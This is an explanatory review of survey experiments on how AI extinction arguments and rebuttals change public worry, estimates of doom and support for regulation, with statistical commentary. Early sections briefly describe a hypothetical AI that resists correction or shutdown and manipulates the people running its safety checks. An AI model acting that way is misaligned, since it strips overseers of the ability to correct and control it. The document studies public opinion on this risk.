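# Survey experiments on AI extinction arguments and rebuttals: how they shift public concern

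## What do these experiments test, and how do they work?

Since 2023, researchers have measured how the public's concern about AI changes after people encounter extinction arguments, rebuttals, or both. An extinction argument is a text, headline or talk claiming that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and a rebuttal is a text giving reasons to doubt one. An article about what AI might do for medicine is neither, because it may reassure readers but doesn't address the argument. Many of these studies are survey experiments, which randomly assign the text each respondent sees. Others question the audience of a talk or debate before and after the event.

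### The argument and the replies to it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the best-known extinction argument in five steps. It is hard to specify what an AI system should do, so a powerful system may end up with a different goal from the one its makers intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents changes to that goal. AI that improves AI could quickly surpass human ability. When people notice a problem and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists. By then it plans and persuades better than they do, so they fail. In another, more mundane route to extinction, someone uses AI to design a pathogen.

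Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that neither route requires an AI that hates people. They also distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain influence over the future. P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or comparable disempowerment. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026), who finds such forecasts hard to believe, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

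Rebuttals dispute different parts of this argument. A common one is that the danger is speculative. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares catastrophic misalignment (an AI system acting disastrously against its makers' intentions) to an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have not yet determined. Narayanan and Kapoor say the true risk may be zero and more research could settle the matter. They add that a system that took its orders too literally would fail ordinary tests long before anyone trusted it with something important.

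Other skeptics think that talk of superintelligence overstates what AI can do. Pinker, quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that grows from animals to humans to machines, and that any system solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been better than the last, with no obvious reason for the improvement to stop just short of human level. GPT-4, for example, could do simple sums that GPT-3 could not. This skeptical rebuttal probably dates faster than the others, which matters when comparing an experiment from 2023 with one from 2026.

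Another rebuttal is that people could keep AI under control. Swoboda and colleagues cite Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer ("don't build one") and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since come to think that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific, arguing that audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and limits on access can keep people in charge without anyone having to approve every decision. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such checks would work against a superintelligence, since it could manipulate the people operating them.

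The remaining reply is that other problems matter more, such as bias, job losses and surveillance. It does not dispute the extinction argument itself, and it often comes with the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI extinction reduces concern about harms AI causes now. Skeptics who give any of these replies can still think AI is important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change.

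Expert disagreement gives some reason to think a text could change people's minds on such questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. Where optimists and pessimists about extinction contradicted each other, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Arguments and evidence can bear on forecasts in a way they rarely bear on values. But the public's objections are rather different from those of podcast guests.

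### What the public objects to

The most prominent extinction message of 2023 was a single sentence. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, the signatories declare that the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The sentence gives no reasons, so its persuasiveness depends on its signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

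Three days later Rethink Priorities, a research organization, began asking a sample of 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with the sentence. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published that August, examines the disagreement (CAIS is the Center's abbreviation). The organization asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers in a few words, then identified the themes in the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could contain several themes.

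| Objection | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to how AI risk was ranked against other threats. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others said climate change was more urgent. The statement itself made the nuclear war comparison, so different wording might have drawn fewer of these objections. People who reject the ranking may also still want governments to act. Fewer than one in ten answers mentioned control of AI, a major topic in the experts' debate, so a rebuttal that focuses on it may address a concern that few readers have.

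These percentages come from an unweighted online sample, so they don't represent the country. A more serious problem, which Rethink Priorities acknowledges, is that the reasons people give may be rationalizations, so they might keep objecting even after hearing a convincing answer. Asking people for their reasons can't settle whether this happens, but showing them an argument and measuring their response comes closer.

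### Likelihood, worry and policy

These experiments can measure how likely people think extinction is, how worried they are, or which policies they support. These are separate outcomes, but people who discuss the studies often treat them as one.

The June 2023 poll shows that people's estimates of extinction risk can diverge widely from how much they worry about AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that adults would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 26% on average, although half would answer below 15% and the most common answer would be around 1%. Yet an estimated 68% would report worrying about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all. The format of the question also matters. In April, when the organization offered verbal categories instead of percentages, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely".

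YouGov, a polling company, found a similar gap that April when it asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Some 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one. For AI the figures happened to be close, at 44% and 46%. Among respondents whose question gave no arguments either way, 57% supported a six-month pause on some AI development, so some people evidently favor a pause without thinking extinction likely. They may be worried about jobs or simply cautious. An experiment that raises P(doom) therefore doesn't necessarily raise support for regulation, so researchers have to ask about both.

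### Who reads what, and when

These experiments randomly assign people to read different texts, so the groups are similar on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups' levels of worry then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the text. Comparing people who chose what to read would prove little, because worried people may seek out extinction arguments.

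The comparison needs a control group, which sees no text or an irrelevant one. An irrelevant text works as a placebo because its readers also spend several minutes reading and answering questions, so taking part cannot by itself explain why the other group differs. The comparison gives the average effect of one text on one sample, usually minutes after reading, but does not identify which individuals changed their minds.

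A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions twice. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. This design shows whose views changed and by how much. Without a comparison group, though, it cannot separate the effect of the talk from other influences, such as having to think about the question twice or wanting to please the organizers. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are also not typical of the public.

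Some researchers combine the two designs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets of articles and questioned them before and after. Four packets explained AI systems in a neutral tone, and a "Doomsday" packet warned of catastrophe. The researchers then excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which removed 3% of the Doomsday readers but 19% of the readers of one neutral packet. Such exclusions are reasonable, since a person who skips a text cannot respond to it, but they also weaken the guarantee of random assignment, because the people left in each group may no longer be alike.

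### An invented experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 1,200 people and ask each to rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7. They then randomly assign 400 to read an extinction argument, 400 the same argument followed by a rebuttal, and 400 an article on the history of the bicycle. Afterwards, everyone rates their worry again and gives a P(doom).

| Text | Worry before | Worry after | Mean P(doom) after |
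|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle article | 4.0 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Argument only | 4.0 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Argument and rebuttal | 4.0 | 4.4 | 15% |

Concern rose by 0.6 points among people who read only the argument. It also rose by 0.1 points in the control group, who read about bicycles instead of AI, so the argument's effect is 0.5 points. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have overstated the effect as 0.6 points.

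Whether half a point is a large effect depends on how much people's answers already differ. Researchers therefore often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33 standard deviations. Readers can compare this figure with one from a study that used a ten-point scale.

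Mean P(doom) is 5 percentage points higher among people who read only the argument (17%) than among those who read about bicycles (12%), a relative increase of 42%. The mean would rise by the same amount if every reader moved up by five points or if one reader in ten moved up by fifty, so it can't show which of these happened.

Another 1,200 people would have produced slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The argument raised worry by 0.5 points, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which excludes zero. The rebuttal's own effect is the difference between people who read both texts and people who read only the argument. It is −0.2 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to just above zero, so the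 rebuttal may have undone most of the argument's effect or none of it. The combined effect of the two texts is the difference between people who read both and the bicycle readers, an increase in worry of 0.3 points.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the text had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as a finding, so the rebuttal, at about 0.06, just misses. That threshold is suited to a single test. If researchers test ten outcomes, from trust in AI companies to support for a pause, and the text affects none of them, the chance that at least one still comes out below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so 0.02 on the pause question becomes 0.20 and no longer counts as a finding. Preregistration also helps. Researchers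 publish their main outcomes, sample size and planned tests before they collect data, so readers can check whether a striking result was the one the researchers set out to look for.

Rethink Priorities broke down objections by age in an analysis it labels exploratory. Among people who disagreed with the statement, younger people cited other priorities more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%, p = 0.0027). That difference would remain significant at the 0.05 level even if a correction for multiple comparisons multiplied the p-value by ten. Older people more often denied that AI would cause extinction (p = 0.048), but this difference would not remain significant if its p-value were doubled.

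### What reading both sides can do

Two-sided exposure means seeing an extinction argument and a rebuttal in the same session. In the invented experiment, half the people who see both might be skeptics, who start at 2 on the worry scale, and half worriers, who start at 6. The result is moderation if the two groups end closer together and polarization if they end further apart. They may also stay where they were. Backfire is a separate effect, in which a message moves people, on average or in an identifiable group, in the opposite direction from the one it argues for.

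A text backfires when it moves people away from the view it supports. If it leaves their views unchanged, it has failed to persuade them but has not backfired. Moderation, say to 3 and 5, need not involve backfire, because each camp has moved toward the view that one of the two texts supports. Polarization, say to 1.5 and 6.5, can happen without backfire if each camp accepts only the text it already agreed with. Backfire can also happen without polarization, for example if an extinction argument made everybody equally less worried.

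The overall average is 4 whether the camps finish at 3 and 5 (moderation), at 2 and 6 (no change), or at 1.5 and 6.5 (polarization). Researchers cannot tell these outcomes apart from that average alone. They also need to know what participants thought before reading anything.

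## How far does reading only one side move people?

People who read or watch a single warning about AI become somewhat more worried about it, on average. Studies with quite different designs find this increase, but their results are less consistent on its size. The first studies after the release of ChatGPT measured people's views before they read anything, but had no control group.

A pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, provides even weaker evidence because it asked people only afterwards whether their minds had changed. Participants spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Some 79% then reported being more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. Those shares are large for such a short exposure, but participants had to recall how worried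 they had been a few minutes earlier, and after seeing alarming material they could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. The 79% figure also doesn't show how much concern rose, since it counts small and large increases alike.

### Ten surveys of fifty people

Alexia Georgiadis came closer to measuring the effect by asking participants for a number twice. Her study was for the Existential Risk Observatory, which had a stake in the result because it wants the public to know more about threats to human survival. She surveyed people in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. As Otto (2023) explains in *Paper Summary*, she ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch adults from Prolific, an online platform that supplies survey participants. The material was ordinary media: three videos (one of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's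 warnings) and seven articles from outlets such as Vox, the *Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Participants estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading. The mean rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or about half the starting figure.

There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of that rise would have happened anyway. The direction of the effect is not seriously in doubt, but 6.8 points is better read as a rough upper limit on the effect of the media items than as an estimate of it.

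Results can also differ as much between surveys as they do within one survey after people read a text. Even after the warnings, Georgiadis's participants gave a lower average than the 26% that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults six months later, with different wording and a different sample. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific samples without reweighting them. He wrote that the platform's users are liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

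Georgiadis found larger effects for videos than articles (by 4.8 points), for women than men (4.3 points), and for people with a bachelor's degree than those with other levels of education (3.0 points). There were only three videos, so the first comparison is between particular items rather than between formats in general. The CNN segment did especially well, which one reader attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the segment is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. The study had fifty people per item, which is too few to settle the disagreement.

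### A measure that can only go up

Georgiadis also counted how many people each item affected. She scored it as an effect on awareness if a participant's estimate of the chance of extinction rose, and as no effect if the estimate stayed the same or fell.

This rule cannot detect backfire. Suppose that after reading an article, 20 of 50 people raise their estimate by ten points, 20 lower it by ten points and ten don't change it. The average change is zero, but under the rule the article "raised awareness" in 40% of readers and had no effect on the rest. If all 50 had lowered their estimates, the score would be 0%, the same as if nobody had changed theirs.

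Under this rule, an article can also score above zero without having any effect. People rarely give exactly the same percentage twice, and someone who answers 10% and then 12% counts as a success. If, by chance, three readers in ten give a higher answer the second time and three in ten give a lower one, an irrelevant text scores 30%. Without a control group, nobody knows what score to expect from such a text.

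Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection when the study came out and proposed using the average change instead. Otto replied that the paper does compare average changes between countries and surveys. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is one such average, and it includes decreases as well as increases, so the ten items together did not backfire on average. A minority could still have moved in the opposite direction. Identifying them would require the spread of individual changes, or separate averages for people who started out skeptical and those who started out worried.

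For a second indicator, participants ranked events that could cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% either moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% across the ten items. This probably measures memory as much as belief, because AI comes easily to mind for someone who has just read that it might end humanity.

### The second round

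In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item and no control group. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The items included a *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument, and another *Time* essay by Barten and Yampolskiy.

| Item | Rise in mean stated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
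|---|---|---|
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | 1.3 |

Every item raised both the stated chance of extinction and concern, but not in proportion. The Fox News video raised the stated chance about as much as *The Economist* did but raised concern only half as much. The essay by Barten and Yampolskiy had one of the smallest effects on the stated chance but a typical effect on concern. So an item can persuade people that extinction is more likely without worrying them much more.

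The observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. Trust may well matter, but these figures are only weak evidence that it does. The two *Time* essays differed by seven points in their effect on the stated chance of extinction, even though they came from the same trusted magazine. Length, authorship and argument also varied along with the outlet, and the observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more.

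With only 50 people per group, chance could also change the order of the items in the table. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points (a plausible guess for answers on a 0 to 100 scale), the standard error of each mean would be 15 ÷ √50, or about 2.1 points, and its 95% interval would extend about four points either way. The interval for the difference between two items would extend about six points either way. The gap between 11 and 4 would be slightly larger than that, but hardly any other gap in the column would be.

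The median changed less for CNN, both Fox News items and the second *Time* essay than for the others. For CNN and the Fox News video, the observatory suspects that a few participants with very high answers account for much of the rise in the mean. A headline figure of nine points may therefore reflect a handful of people who became very frightened, while many others barely changed their answers.

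Before seeing any material, only about 6.9% of participants in the December 2022 round named AI among three events that could cause human extinction. In the April 2023 round the figure was 12.3%, and at least 80% of the participants in each survey had heard of ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking the question, counting "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology", and now puts awareness in the United States at 34%. For many readers in 2022, the article was probably their first encounter with the argument. That is true of fewer readers today, so the same article might move them less. The effect on the ranking indicator would shrink in any case, because people who already put AI at the top of their list cannot move it any higher.

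### Stories with a victim

A text's effect also depends on how it is written. Tabi Ward tested this in an honours thesis with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the results. Ward's team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them to match in length and tone. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

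Every story raised concern, and the versions with a victim raised it significantly more. The second result is more reliable. Everyone read something alarming and answered the questions twice, so any tendency to report more concern the second time would have affected both versions alike. If Ward assigned the versions at random, as is usual in such designs, the gap between them is due to the writing.

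Most of these stories concern present harms. The one exception, which was also the most compelling, describes a hypothetical future in which an identifiable person falls victim to a nerve agent designed by AI. Extinction arguments usually describe billions of future deaths without an identifiable victim, which is close to the statistical version that worked less well. An experiment that uses a dry extinction argument may therefore underestimate how much a novelist or filmmaker could move people with the same idea.

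### Fear, hope and a control group

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) asked the blog's readers to read an essay and answer some questions. It randomly assigned them one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated placebo, using the last digit of their date of birth. According to the blog's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, the AI risk essays did significantly better than the placebo, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

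In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of an article's tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, which she wrote herself to keep them comparable. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

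The hope article is still a warning rather than a rebuttal, because saying that researchers are working hard to prevent a catastrophe implies that there is one to prevent. The experiment therefore compares three ways of delivering a warning, and none of its groups heard that the warning might be wrong.

The fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The order was the same when participants rated the level of risk from 1 to 7 and when they estimated the likelihood of extinction over five and ten years. Political scientists at the University of Zurich also found that headlines about catastrophic AI made people more afraid of such scenarios.

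Reading the fear article shifted answers at both ends of the scale, though more than nine in ten readers still did not choose the top rating. The share who rated the risk of extinction "extremely high" was 9% among these readers and 2% in the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and the seven-point gap in "extremely high" ratings has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

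Readers also found the fear article less credible, and Roniger's analysis suggests that this limited its effect on perceived risk. An equally frightening but more believable article would presumably have raised it more.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern from perceived risk. Roniger asked whether participants would support a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the data don't support the claim, made in an automatically generated summary of her post, that hope creates more support for regulation. It is safer to conclude that hope did no worse than fear, even though it raised perceived risk less.

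Roniger offers an explanation. Readers of the hope article were more inclined to think regulation would work, and people who believe a danger is real but unstoppable have little reason to want an agency.

The fear article increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. Support was higher among participants who felt more afraid and lower among those who felt more hopeful. Older people and women were also more likely to favor a pause. The question used the wording of a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll and began with a short overview of opinions about a pause, so even the control group had read a little about the debate before answering.

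Roniger also asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months. Readers of the fear and hope articles were more likely than the control group to say they did, though the effects were fairly small. Intentions are easy to state, and Roniger did not follow up to see whether people acted on them.

Roniger's explanations are less secure than her comparisons between groups. Participants were randomly assigned to read the fear article, but those who were frightened by it may have already distrusted technology and would have supported a pause anyway. Her mediation analysis, which reports that the article worked by making people afraid, therefore compares people who differ in more than what they read. Ward's finding that vividness explains why stories with a victim work better has the same problem. Roniger also used only one article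 for each tone, so something else about the articles could be responsible. She agrees that they differ in other ways, which is why she asked participants what they had felt.

She also writes that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing among statistical methods. Some of her secondary results, such as the effects of age and sex, could therefore be due to chance. The consistent ordering of the three articles on perceived risk is harder to dismiss. She did not measure views beforehand, so the experiment gives averages for each group and cannot show which readers changed their views.

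According to Roniger, Republicans perceived more risk from AI than other participants but were less supportive of regulating it. Arguments that further raise their estimate of the danger might do little to increase their support for regulation, since they probably object to the regulator.

### Willingness to act

A bigger British trial suggests that warning people about extinction can be a poor way to get them to act. The main published source for it is *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay whose author thinks campaigners should begin with more immediate harms. According to the essay, Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, ran the preregistered trial in March 2026, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored highest on the Lab's index of willingness to act, at 100, followed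 by job losses at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction, the lowest, at 14.

Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the Lab, appears to be the plan behind the trial. In it, the Lab promised to measure actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, as well as intentions. According to the essay, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

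The index presumably scores harms relative to one another, since its best performer gets exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that reading about extinction made anyone less willing. Those readers could still be more willing to act than people who read nothing. The results for job losses also suggest that worry and action have different causes. The essay notes that job losses are often the first harm people mention in surveys, yet they scored well below environmental damage.

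The essay finds the same pattern outside the experiments. About 300 people attended the largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is suggestive at most, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and people living near a proposed data center have electricity bills and water supplies to protect.

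The essay also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This concern may therefore have declined in these countries over roughly the period when more Americans came to name AI as a possible cause of extinction. The questions and countries differ, so the two trends do not contradict each other. But anyone who assumes that a gain of a point or two after reading an article will add up across a population as people read more articles has to explain this decline.

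### Do warnings move people more than reassurance?

In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025, *Science Communication*) tested an article about AI's benefits and another about its risks. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article made beliefs about AI's impact 0.40 points more favorable, while the risks article made them 0.80 points less favorable.

The twofold difference between the risks article and the reassuring one is not strong evidence that warnings are generally more persuasive. People may have responded more to the risks article because they give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, as psychologists have found in many settings. But the experiment had only one article on each side, and the risks article may have made its case better. Two warnings can differ by more than that. In the Existential Risk Observatory's second round, two from the same magazine raised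 the stated chance of extinction by 11 points and by 4, though those groups were small and had no controls. In Ward's stories, too, adding a victim changed a story's effect without changing the harm it described.

People's starting point on the scale could also explain some of the gap. If the average answer without either article were 4.5 out of 7, the benefits article could raise it by at most 2.5 points and the risks article could lower it by at most 3.5. The benefits article would then have moved the average 16% of the available distance and the risks article 23%, a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2. Readers may also have seen the benefits described many times, at least in advertising, and an article that repeats what people already believe is unlikely to change their answers much.

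A fairer test would use perhaps ten articles on each side, after other readers had rated them for vividness and credibility. Researchers could then check whether the average effects of the warning and reassuring articles differed by more than the effects of articles on the same side usually do.

Other experiments confirm that it matters whether people read good or bad news about AI, but they don't settle which has the larger effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), people in a nationally representative sample expressed more support for AI after text that presented it as social progress than after text that presented it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film AIs made no difference. The difference between the two text groups doesn't show how much each text changed support.

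Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, report two preregistered experiments in Germany. Among 862 people who read a news-style article about AI, emphasizing progress instead of risk increased trust in AI. Among 868 others who talked to a chatbot, the same emphasis worked indirectly, by reducing fear. The researchers call the effects modest. Like the 2021 experiment, these two concern attitudes to AI in general, so they don't show whether participants' views on extinction changed.

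Reassurance can change what people want governments to do. In another preregistered experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies to help others adopt AI-enabled technology.

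Roniger's hope article and the positive messages of Brodeur and colleagues had opposite effects on views about regulation. Both were upbeat, but Roniger's article was upbeat about efforts to contain a danger, whereas the messages were upbeat about AI itself. A cheerful tone therefore predicts little about policy views. The effect depends on whether the good news gives people reason to think that rules are needed and will work, or that they are unnecessary.

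### The missing rebuttal

No published experiment seems to have compared people who read only a skeptical rebuttal with a control group. Studies that use articles about AI's benefits don't show the effect of a rebuttal, because those articles don't answer the extinction argument.

Reading only a rebuttal might lower concern, as its author intends, or raise it. A text explaining why AI will not wipe out humanity must first mention that it might, and for a reader who has never considered this, the mention could matter more than the reasons. Raising concern in this way was a serious possibility in December 2022, when about one participant in fourteen named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. It is less likely now, though a majority of Americans still don't name AI.

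The invented experiment with the bicycle article could test this if the researchers added a fourth group of 400 people who read only the rebuttal. The bicycle readers finished at 4.1 on the seven-point worry scale, and the rebuttal lowered worry by 0.2 points among people who had also read the argument. If the rebuttal-only group finished at 3.9, the rebuttal would have the same effect with or without the argument. If that group finished at 4.2, the rebuttal would have slightly raised worry among people who hadn't read the argument, while lowering it among those who had.

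The study would also need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 400 per group, researchers would usually miss it.

The choice of outcome measure would matter as much as the sample. The most common objection to the Center for AI Safety's statement was that other problems deserve priority. A rebuttal based on that objection might reduce support for making extinction a global priority without changing readers' P(doom), because it gives them no reason to think extinction is less likely. A rebuttal based on the claim that AI lacks the necessary abilities should lower P(doom), at least among readers who still believe that claim after using current models.

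## What happens when a rebuttal is printed beside the argument?

When people read an extinction argument together with replies to it, the replies seem to cancel most of the argument's effect and may even reverse it. In one small survey, some people changed their estimate of the danger after reading both sides, and three quarters of them lowered it. This appears to be the only survey that has printed real rebuttals under extinction arguments, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw them. Other researchers used random assignment, but they paired warnings about AI with reassurance instead of rebuttals.

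### What theory predicts

Political scientists have studied a similar problem with "frames", ways of presenting an issue that emphasize some considerations over others. For example, a plan to limit a city's growth can be presented as being about protecting open land or about the price of housing. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to opposing frames on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, leaving people's opinions roughly where they would have been without either. A stronger frame usually had more influence than a weaker one, even when people heard the weaker one more often.

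Before their experiment, Chong and Druckman asked other people to rate how persuasive each frame was. Without those ratings, their theory could explain any result, because researchers could call whichever frame had more effect the stronger one. Researchers who study AI messages have mostly skipped this step.

In the invented experiment, people who read about bicycles finished at 4.1 on the worry scale, and people who read only the extinction argument finished at 4.6. If the argument and the rebuttal are equally strong, people who read both should finish near 4.1. They should finish closer to 4.6 if the argument is stronger, and below 4.1 if the rebuttal is stronger.

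A rebuttal may affect readers more than a competing frame does, because it gives them a reason to reject a step of the argument. Experiments on competing frames may therefore understate the effect of a good rebuttal.

### Forty people who saw counterarguments

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, were writing short summaries of arguments for AI risk. They wondered whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to move the public, so they surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. AI Impacts reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, warning that the poll was small and informal, without careful analysis or error checking.

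AI Impacts recruited participants through Positly, an online survey platform. Participants first estimated P(doom), assuming humanity develops very advanced AI. Each then read one of eleven short arguments (one was a placebo), rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated P(doom) again.

The published versions of the arguments, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, have two to four steps each, followed by one to three counterarguments. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that did both better than humans would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Like this one, most of the counterarguments are rebuttals because they dispute a particular step of the argument.

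Forty people saw an argument with its counterarguments. Of these, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Grace and Young were puzzled that people often lowered their estimate while calling the argument fairly compelling. They suspected the counterarguments were the cause and removed them in the second and fourth rounds. Estimates rose overall in both rounds.

| What people read | Raised P(doom) | Same answer | Lowered P(doom) |
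|---|---|---|---|
| Argument with counterarguments (40 people) | 17.5% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Argument alone, main round (about 500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Nearly the same share of people raised their estimate with and without counterarguments. But when counterarguments were present, more than three times as large a share lowered it, and far fewer left it unchanged. One reading is that a short argument doesn't change most people's estimates, and that a counterargument gives many of them a reason to lower theirs. It may have much less effect on the few people the argument does alarm. However, each round surveyed different people, so the percentages can't show what any one person would have done.

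A sign test can show whether the split of 21 against 7 could be due to chance. It uses only the direction of each change and leaves out the 12 people who did not move. If the text had no effect, each of the other 28 would be as likely to go up as down, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time, giving a p-value of about 0.01. In the main round, the split was 100 against 75 (20% and 15% of 500 people), and the same test gives a p-value of 0.06 to 0.07, depending on the method of calculation.

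The evidence that P(doom) fell among people who saw counterarguments is stronger than the evidence that it rose among people who saw only arguments, even though the first group was less than a tenth the size of the second. Comparing the two groups' results directly gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the groups almost certainly responded differently.

It is less certain that the counterarguments were the reason. Grace and Young added or removed them between rounds instead of assigning them at random within a round. People who sign up for a survey on one day may differ from those who sign up on another, and the researchers were still adjusting the survey. About 70% of the 40 people changed their answers, twice the rate in the main round, which suggests that something else changed too. The way people entered their answers had a large effect on how often they changed them.

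Still, Grace and Young had a specific explanation, changed the survey to test it, and twice got the result they expected. The second result is stronger evidence than the first, because the totals imply that the smaller round without counterarguments had only about 30 people. I would call the reversal likely but unproven if the group were larger, but it had only forty people spread over as many as eleven arguments, or about four per argument.

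### Below the starting point

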